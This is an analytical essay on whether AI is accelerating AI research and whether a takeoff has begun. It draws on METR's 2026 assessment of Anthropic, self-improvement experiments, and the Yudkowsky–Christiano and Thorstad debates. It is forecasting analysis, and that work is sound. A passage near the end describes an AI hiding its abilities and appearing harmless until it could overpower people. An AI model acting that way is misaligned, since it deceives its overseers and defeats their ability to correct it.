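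The remaining tasks also get harder as an agent solves the easy ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, and the gain per round shrank towards zero. They found a similar decline in 401 real development sessions, where each revision tended to change less code than the last. But the same decline occurred in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. Software has continued to improve even though human programmers' work also levels off within a session.

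Some self-modification loops end because the model stops making changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own standing instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 usually said it was finished within three rounds, while GPT-4o almost never did and in one run continued for 101 rounds, adding increasingly elaborate text. Neither behaviour shows how much room for improvement was left.

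If a loop does reach a real ceiling, that ceiling is specific to that model in that kind of harness. Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score rose from 50% to 59.5% without further self-improvement. The newer model scored only 19% in the original harness, so the loop's improvements still helped after the model changed.

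Such gains do not always carry over to other models or tasks. A harness developed with o3-mini on Polyglot, another programming benchmark, added only about one point when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used it. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which a harness tuned on one set of tasks helped only partly on others. If each new model makes much of the previous harness obsolete, improvements to harnesses will not compound across model generations.

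Running more copies of the same model may not extend what it can do either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents based on models from one family, and most of the agents failed on the same 23 of the 55 problems. If a company ran a million copies of one model as researchers, the copies could share blind spots too.

The levelling-off of these loops is therefore fair evidence against a takeoff in which a current model rewrites only its own harness, but weak evidence about a loop that also retrains the model, which is how AI companies make progress. A forecaster might give a takeoff threshold an 80% probability, with 20 of those points on takeoffs driven by the harness alone. Even if experiments ruled out all of those takeoffs, the probability would fall only to 75% (60 of the remaining 80 points).

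### Varying labour and computing power separately

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, propose experiments to test whether software progress could drive a takeoff. One would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how many useful algorithms each group finds. If groups with small budgets do nearly as well, a shortage of chips would hardly slow a large workforce of AI researchers. The result could decide the forecast, because in one of their calculations, accounting for limited computing power cuts the estimated returns to research by two thirds, to below the level needed for a takeoff.

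A fuller version would vary labour as well. One group would have ten times the usual labour, another ten times the usual computing power, a third ten times both, and a fourth the usual amount of each. The output of the group with extra labour alone would show how well labour can replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle from company data. The group with ten times both is needed to detect duplicated work. If its output rose only fivefold, researchers would be duplicating each other's work even with ample computing power.

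AI agents would make convenient subjects because an experimenter can copy them and they don't drop out if randomly assigned to the less favorable group. But the existing AI research loops don't show whether the agents' thinking or their experiments are scarce. AIDE² gave each agent a single budget for both, so its results can't separate the two. Srikanth and colleagues could find out which is scarce by repeating the runs with separate budgets.

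Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose another test, which they have not run. They would keep the model fixed, add tools to the harness one at a time, and record the gain per round and the number of problems the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If each new tool revived the gains, that would show that the harness, not the model, had caused the earlier plateau. They think safety auditors should therefore watch for changes to the harness as well as for newly trained models.

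Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms, and whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. One reader of their proposal doubted that such experiments would add much to existing research, and preferred to study what prevents AI from doing real research jobs, such as its difficulty in learning continuously. Cost is a more certain obstacle, because only a few companies can afford to test an algorithm in a training run as large as those used for the largest models.

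## The record at successive capability levels, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, the longest software tasks that AI models could complete went from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take more than a working day. For most of those years, nobody could detect any effect on the pace of AI research. At Anthropic, the pace picked up around October 2025, and the first independent measurement of the change appeared thirteen months later.

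### From seconds to working days

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. The estimate depends heavily on the required success rate. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do 20-minute tasks half the time, but only two-minute tasks 80% of the time.

| Model | Date | Task length | Sign that AI was speeding up AI research |
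|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Seconds | None |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 20 minutes | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Anthropic's engineers were each producing more code |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Anthropic's benchmark scores had begun to rise faster, partly for other reasons |
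| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours | Anthropic's staff thought AI had doubled their speed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | Anthropic's staff thought AI had quadrupled their speed |

*The Autonomous Frontier* reports figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's original set of tasks. METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which changed some of the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on the original tasks was 30 minutes.

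Estimates for single models are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty, so the apparent doubling in the three months after GPT-5 could have been much smaller or larger. *The Autonomous Frontier* extrapolated from that doubling and predicted ten-hour tasks by spring 2026, which was about right.

From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task that models could complete doubled about fourteen times, but unevenly. GPT-4, its November 2023 update, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo all scored three or four minutes, so someone looking back in April 2024 would have seen a year without progress. By early 2026, task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

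Capability can grow faster because people find better methods, so faster growth alone does not show that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 in three of them, including METR's task lengths. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The arrival of reasoning models therefore seems to explain most of the speed-up. If AI's contributions to research had been driving it, the trend for reasoning models should have curved upwards.

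Forecasters can't calculate how far later models improved on Claude Mythos Preview, because its figure is only a lower bound.

Anthropic's code output gives an earlier sign of change inside a company. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged into its software per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

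### How much faster staff thought they were

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI speeds up their work. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer was 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. By November 2026, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12 times with the company's internal models.

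Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question Anthropic put to its staff and how long they spent answering it. It adds that if Anthropic does not think the survey means much, the company should say so or stop publishing it. These doubts are reasonable, given that the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

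Cotra offers a way to check the figure of 12. An AI model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. For better algorithms alone to double the pace of progress, they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of each, and computing power stays fixed, then making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months at the faster pace, even more labour is needed. Cotra estimates roughly 10 times as much.

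This is close to what the staff reported, and would still be close if they overestimated by as much as METR's programmers did, which would reduce the 12 to 8. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a much smaller gain in labour would double the pace if labour and computing power substitute for each other more easily than Cotra assumes.

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop would sustain itself if productivity rose twelvefold over a gain of 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's internal models have presumably gained more than 16 points. If they have gained 24, a twelvefold rise in productivity implies a loop gain of about 0.67, and an eightfold rise implies about 0.56.

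### Anthropic's successive findings

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in AI or in other important fields. Because its models had reached the top of most of the company's own tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

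METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey could not distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, because the lowest answer it offered was that replacement was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 2% would all have chosen that answer, and so would sixteen people who thought it was 40%.

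Five employees had chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, which METR thought could push answers towards lower risk. One of them never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

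METR also objected to the threshold itself. AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that the model could not replace researchers, because many people outside Anthropic had access to it and some of them would have noticed if it could. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of work inside Anthropic, which outsiders could not observe.

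Anthropic's July 2026 policy also sets a threshold for acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the increase.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|
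| February | Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research |
| April | With Claude Mythos Preview, the overall gain was "well short of" a factor of two |
| August | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Late September | The speed-up was at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
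| 10 November | The company had met it |

The August statement was more confident than the company's private view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public risk report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which readers of the public version could not have distinguished from 1.2.

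Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September estimate comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model. The early November statement appeared in the company's filing for its share offering.

As Zinner points out, the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and the amended filing of 10 November are compatible. The system card covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

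The speed-up probably rose more gradually than the record's sudden shift from several negative findings to a positive one suggests. Each negative finding was compatible with any speed-up below two, so these findings were about as informative as a record of spillovers that did not start an epidemic. The estimates of 1.5 and 1.97 are more informative, like the sizes of the infection chains, but outsiders learned the second only in November.

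### Single improvements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The evidence from Anthropic's main rivals is much narrower. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites one example from each. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This made an important part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster and cut the model's total training time by 1%. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that predicts a larger model's next words for the larger one to check. The speculator made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

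Both examples are recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, since an AI system helped to improve an AI system. But Google DeepMind would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve Gemini's training time. OpenAI's gain is larger and would let it run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it makes models more efficient to run, not more capable. Neither example shows how much AI has changed either company's overall pace.

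### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

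The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within the team.

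The result depends on how METR analysed the scores, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Or Anthropic may have understated the abilities of its earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth for Anthropic too.

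METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial increase in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure because benchmark scores measure how fast models improve, not why. METR had to infer the cause from interviews and internal data, most of which it could not publish.

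Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck to progress accelerating further over the next year. They also found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

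Several details of the process could have affected the findings. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's models are increasingly reaching the top of METR's benchmarks, but this would make recent progress look slower than it is, so it cannot explain the measured acceleration.

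Despite these weaknesses, the assessment is better evidence than the staff surveys. METR used scores that did not depend on anyone's impression of their own speed, and it included models Anthropic had not released.

### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, the rate of published discoveries should have risen. In August 2026, METR looked for such a rise in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, treating January 2026 as the likely turning point. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI.

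Disclosures of security vulnerabilities in some widely used software rose sharply in 2026. Developers of cURL, a program for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from six in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and researchers used AI to find at least 18 of those. Many of the new vulnerabilities were minor, however. Of the 36 in cURL, 22 were of low severity. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed across all software rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10% in one database.

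In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers per month rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers need not mean more discoveries, so METR also checked well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three problems from those lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration because few problems on the lists are solved in any year.

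Many of the recent discoveries seem to have needed little expert prompting. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that experts may still have contributed by choosing the problems, training the models or checking the solutions.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress, which matters most for takeoff. It examined seven long-running efforts to make a computation faster or more efficient. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013 and was still doing so. A language model had contributed one small change, which made Stockfish 0.6% faster. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions, but they accounted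 for little of the total progress.

METR found this puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used a simple model, at trivial cost, to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. METR suggested that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for better algorithms, or that AI may be better suited to security. Discoveries may also be harder to track in some fields than in others.

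Secrecy may also explain the flat public record for algorithms. AI companies have strong reasons to publish a new proof or warn users about a vulnerability, but a better training algorithm is worth more to them if competitors do not have it. Some companies also make it harder for outsiders to discover such algorithms. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, to be less helpful with developing leading AI models. The public record is therefore weak evidence about progress inside the companies, where people can use stronger models without that restriction.

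### What the public record leaves out

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", so outside experts might have drawn different conclusions.

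Members of the British parliament have tried to see METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied to them on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted version, because the information could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business and technology committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

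Forecasters miss even more when models are not released. Mowshowitz observes that anyone who plots only the public models can argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's calculations, its earlier models had improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. The next model for general release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the trend, within the margin of error. Someone who followed only general releases would have seen ordinary progress while Anthropic's staff were working with a much stronger model.

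By August 2026, Anthropic had probably been progressing at about twice its old pace for most of a year. The public evidence then was a company statement that the pace had "not yet" doubled, released models that fit the old trend apart from one jump, and flat records for public algorithms. A forecaster who relied on this evidence would have underestimated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report METR's view that the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

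This episode gives some empirical support to the assumption in the earlier examples that a takeoff might take about a year to become visible. A takeoff would probably have larger effects than a doubling and so be harder to conceal, but METR was able to measure the doubling only because Anthropic gave it access.

Concealment weakens the evidence from not having seen a takeoff, much as delay does. In the example with eight levels and an 80% prior, passing four levels without a takeoff lowers the probability to 67%. If companies had a 50% chance of keeping a takeoff at those levels hidden until now, the probability falls only to 75%, with a 50% chance that the threshold is still ahead and a 25% chance that a company has already crossed it. A 50% chance of concealment is too high for a takeoff that began years ago, since its effects would have reached the public by now, but it may be reasonable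 for one that began this autumn.

Anthropic's redactions also bias the record. The company removed information because publishing it could accelerate other developers, so it is most likely to withhold the evidence most relevant to a takeoff.

### Which of the three events has occurred

Acceleration has occurred, at least at Anthropic. METR's figures are uncertain, but even its cautious estimate is an acceleration of 1.3 times, and Anthropic agrees that AI is responsible for most of the increase. The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole.

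Nobody has observed a takeoff. Whether one has begun is harder to say, because METR's 1.9 is an average over a year. Anthropic's pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, or it could have climbed steadily from 1.0 to 2.8 over the year, which gives the same average and total progress. If each pattern continued for another year, the steady pace would produce 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the rising one would produce 3.7. A pace that kept rising because of AI's own improvements would be a takeoff.

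The loop gain is uncertain for the same reason. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase to 1.9, it has raised the pace from 1 to 1.72, which implies a loop gain of 0.42. The ends of METR's interval give 0.29 and 0.59, and the figure for all developers gives 0.24. All are below the threshold of one, but the formula assumes that AI's effect on the pace has finished building up. If it hasn't, the gain could be above one, since the pace in such a loop would also pass through 1.72 as it accelerated.

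METR found that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This is the best evidence that the loop of AI improving AI still depends on people. It makes it less likely that a takeoff is already under way, though people could remain essential for a while even as progress sped up.

A runaway rise to superintelligence, the last of the three events, has not occurred.

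## How forecasters have read the record

Forecasters mostly agree about what has happened so far, but they disagree about what each theory of takeoff predicted, and so about which theories the record counts against. Readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued about this directly in 2022. Much of this disagreement reappears in the responses to METR's report on Anthropic.

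### Did fast-takeoff theories predict an explosion by now?

Woodside (2022), in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, listed cases in which AI was helping to improve AI. Google had used it to design AI chips, for example, and programmers were writing code with GitHub Copilot. Woodside concluded that recursive self-improvement had already begun, although it still relied on people.

One commenter argued that self-improvement without a takeoff was evidence against a fast takeoff. A fast-takeoff theory allowed for either an explosion by 2022 or the exponential progress that people saw, while a slow-takeoff theory allowed only for the exponential progress. The slow-takeoff theory therefore gave the observed outcome a higher probability, and by Bayes' rule everyone should move at least a little towards it.

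A defender of fast takeoff replied that no fast-takeoff theory had predicted that minor productivity gains would lead to an explosion by 2022. The absence of an explosion by then was about equally likely under fast takeoff and the rival theory, so it favoured neither.

The critic is right that the absence of a takeoff should lower belief in fast takeoff, but the defender is right that the change should be small. Suppose an advocate of fast takeoff had expected a 2% chance of an explosion by 2022. The absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which lowers a 50% belief in fast takeoff to 49.5%. The belief would stay at 50% only if the advocate had considered an explosion by 2022 impossible.

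Another commenter in the thread made a stronger argument. On a slow path, AI might do 60% of the work of improving AI, then 90%, then 98%, before people stop contributing. Fast-takeoff theories predict less help from AI before takeoff. Every useful contribution from AI that doesn't set off a takeoff is therefore some evidence for the slow path. The commenter conceded that this evidence might be weak, but complained that advocates of fast takeoff had made few concrete claims about what would surprise them.

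The defender answered that the theories disagree about how sharply progress will accelerate, not about how much AI will have achieved before then. The defender also admitted that both sides had been slow to commit themselves. In about an hour of talking to Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both favour slow takeoff, the defender had struggled to find a disagreement with them about the next five years that was large enough to bet on.

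A participant in a later discussion put numbers on the argument about AI's usefulness. Suppose a fast-takeoff theory implies that yearly AI revenue just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The participant expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, so two of the six factors of ten would have passed without a takeoff. Under the fast-takeoff theory, the probability of that was 2/3. If it was certain under a slow-takeoff theory, observing it would multiply the odds of slow takeoff by 3/2. If revenue reached $100 billion without a takeoff, the multiplier would rise to 3.

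However, evidence for a slow takeoff over a fast one is not evidence against takeoff. The critic had described the slow theory as ordinary exponential growth, but the defender pointed out that Christiano and Cotra expect growth to be faster than exponential, so in the terms used here they expect a takeoff that lasts for years. Suppose someone is certain that a takeoff will come and thinks there is a one in three chance that it will be fast. An observation that is twice as probable under a slow takeoff as under a fast one lowers that chance to one in five, but the person should still be certain that a takeoff will come.

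### What the debaters committed themselves to

The complaint about missing predictions is partly fair. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the arguments Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged online in 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another until the company can dominate most industries. He thought history contained at most three bursts of mutual improvement large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

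Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and a single team can supply only a few of them.

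Engelbart's project was an early self-improvement loop that did not take off. Yudkowsky attributed its failure mainly to low "recursivity", meaning that the team's output fed back slowly into its own work. Hanson said he was not sure he understood the term. Yudkowsky's explanation is plausible, since low recursivity resembles a low loop gain. But unless someone can measure recursivity in advance, an advocate of takeoff can use it to explain away any loop that fails.

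According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky thought that once researchers started building human-like AI, it would reach superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. The years without a takeoff before human-like AI could not test this prediction.

In 2021, Yudkowsky debated Christiano, who, like Hanson before him, argued that change would be gradual. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay roughly normal until AI ended the world, partly because regulation would keep useful AI out of most industries. Normal economic growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with both views.

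Christiano and Yudkowsky's views on self-improvement are easier to test. Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but suggested that the mediocre period might last only a month. Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually and make programming much faster before any takeoff. The record favours Christiano. AI has been speeding up Anthropic's research for many months, and the speedup has neither stalled nor exploded. That counts heavily against a one-month mediocre period, but less against Yudkowsky's wider view, because he insisted that it did not depend on any one scenario.

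Christiano also sketched a schedule in which, once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three months. METR measured a doubling at only one company, but we can still compare it with this schedule. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025 and then followed the schedule, it would have been four times the old pace by April 2026 and eight times by July. METR's average of 1.9 over the year rules that out. If the pace reached double only this autumn, the schedule is still untested, and it would fit all the remaining doublings into the next year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

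Two of Yudkowsky's other arguments would make the absence of a takeoff so far uninformative. Astral Codex Ten illustrates one of them with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society is transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200. Tripling every year is steady exponential growth, which is not a takeoff as defined here, so the example illustrates how AI could have sudden effects without one.

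Another argument is that a capable AI might hide its abilities. If an AI needed four times its present intelligence to overpower people, and its intelligence doubled every six months, its best strategy might be to appear harmless for a year. Forecasters would almost certainly see no takeoff whether or not an AI was hiding its abilities, so this absence is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

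### Thorstad's case for a low prior

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the probability of a takeoff should have been very low to begin with. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by about as much as ours exceeds that of mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that such claims need extraordinary evidence, and that showing they are possible is not enough.

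One forecaster points out that accelerating growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extrapolated earlier growth to an infinite population in 2026. Population forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as the fish left in a pond are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. He says AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

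One possible reply draws on Eth and Davidson's model, which already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that model, takeoff depends on how fast the difficulty grows. In Thorstad's own example, transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which makes 21.5 doublings. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research to keep up the pace, which is 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistor counts. In Eth and Davidson's model, any ratio above one is enough for a takeoff if the product can do all the research.

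Chips did not take off, because they could not design their successors alone and each new generation needed new factories. So an eighteenfold fall in productivity doesn't by itself rule out a takeoff. Thorstad's argument is stronger for AI software. The rough estimates of the ratio given earlier ran from 0.85 to 1.35, so a slightly faster rise in difficulty could push it below one.

Yudkowsky replies that past growth rates reflect the speed of human thought. He asked why minds running a million times faster would still take a year and a half to produce their next generation of chips. Astral Codex Ten accepts the point but adds that, at such speeds, other inputs would limit the rate of growth. Thorstad makes much the same argument about bottlenecks.

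Thorstad also argues against a runaway rise to superintelligence, which goes further than a takeoff as the term is used here. Someone could accept his whole case and still expect progress to accelerate for several years before levelling off.

The record has little effect on a forecaster who starts with a very low prior. Suppose the prior is 1%, and half of that was on takeoff starting at levels AI has already passed. The posterior is 0.5%. A forecaster who started at 60% would fall to 43%. Confidence like Thorstad's therefore has to come from his arguments about growth, because the absence of a takeoff so far adds little support. Evidence for takeoff would hardly move him either. An observation twice as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it isn't would raise 1% only to 2%.

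### Responses to METR's report

Before METR's report, Todd considered whether a jump in Anthropic's scores was the start of an acceleration. He suggested several explanations that don't require a feedback loop. One result has little effect on a trend. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and might have caught up. It might also have trained an unusually large model, which would bring progress forward in a way it could not keep repeating.

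METR's finding addresses some of these doubts, because METR used a year of results and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But its estimate was lower when it included other developers' models, so Anthropic may still have been catching up to some extent.

Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version. Her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on AI speeding up researchers by larger and larger factors. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress will keep accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than that difficulty. A one-year average is not enough to tell whether it will.

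In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards full automation of AI R&D coming sooner, because AI is already speeding up research more than he had expected and is improving faster. He updates only moderately towards progress continuing to accelerate after full automation. He divides the feedback loop into three stages.

| Stage of the loop | What METR's report suggests | Davidson's update |
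|---|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | AI's contribution grew a lot while capability rose by about two years' worth of normal progress | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Progress doubled although growth in training compute did not speed up | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | Factors other than AI probably helped in late 2025 | A bit stronger |

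Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to revise their estimate of at least one of these stages, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore conclude that research effort yields more than they had thought. A higher yield would also strengthen the loop once AI is doing the research.

The loop gain is the product of the three stages. If a forecaster had put it at 0.4 and then raised the estimates for the stages by 50%, 5% and 10%, the gain would become 0.4 × 1.5 × 1.05 × 1.1 = 0.69, still below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. Davidson likewise concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

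Davidson is most cautious about computing power. In his first version, posted on 12 November, he wrote that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views. Six days later, he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme one, that extra labour barely helps unless growth in computing power speeds up too. A shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. It may also take larger training runs to discover some algorithms.

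The change of wording was justified. Mowshowitz writes that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", but METR reported only that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next year, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR adds that both its researchers and Anthropic's are quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

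The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasts have moved repeatedly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

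METR's report changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) much more. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. After estimating the date with several methods, they now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

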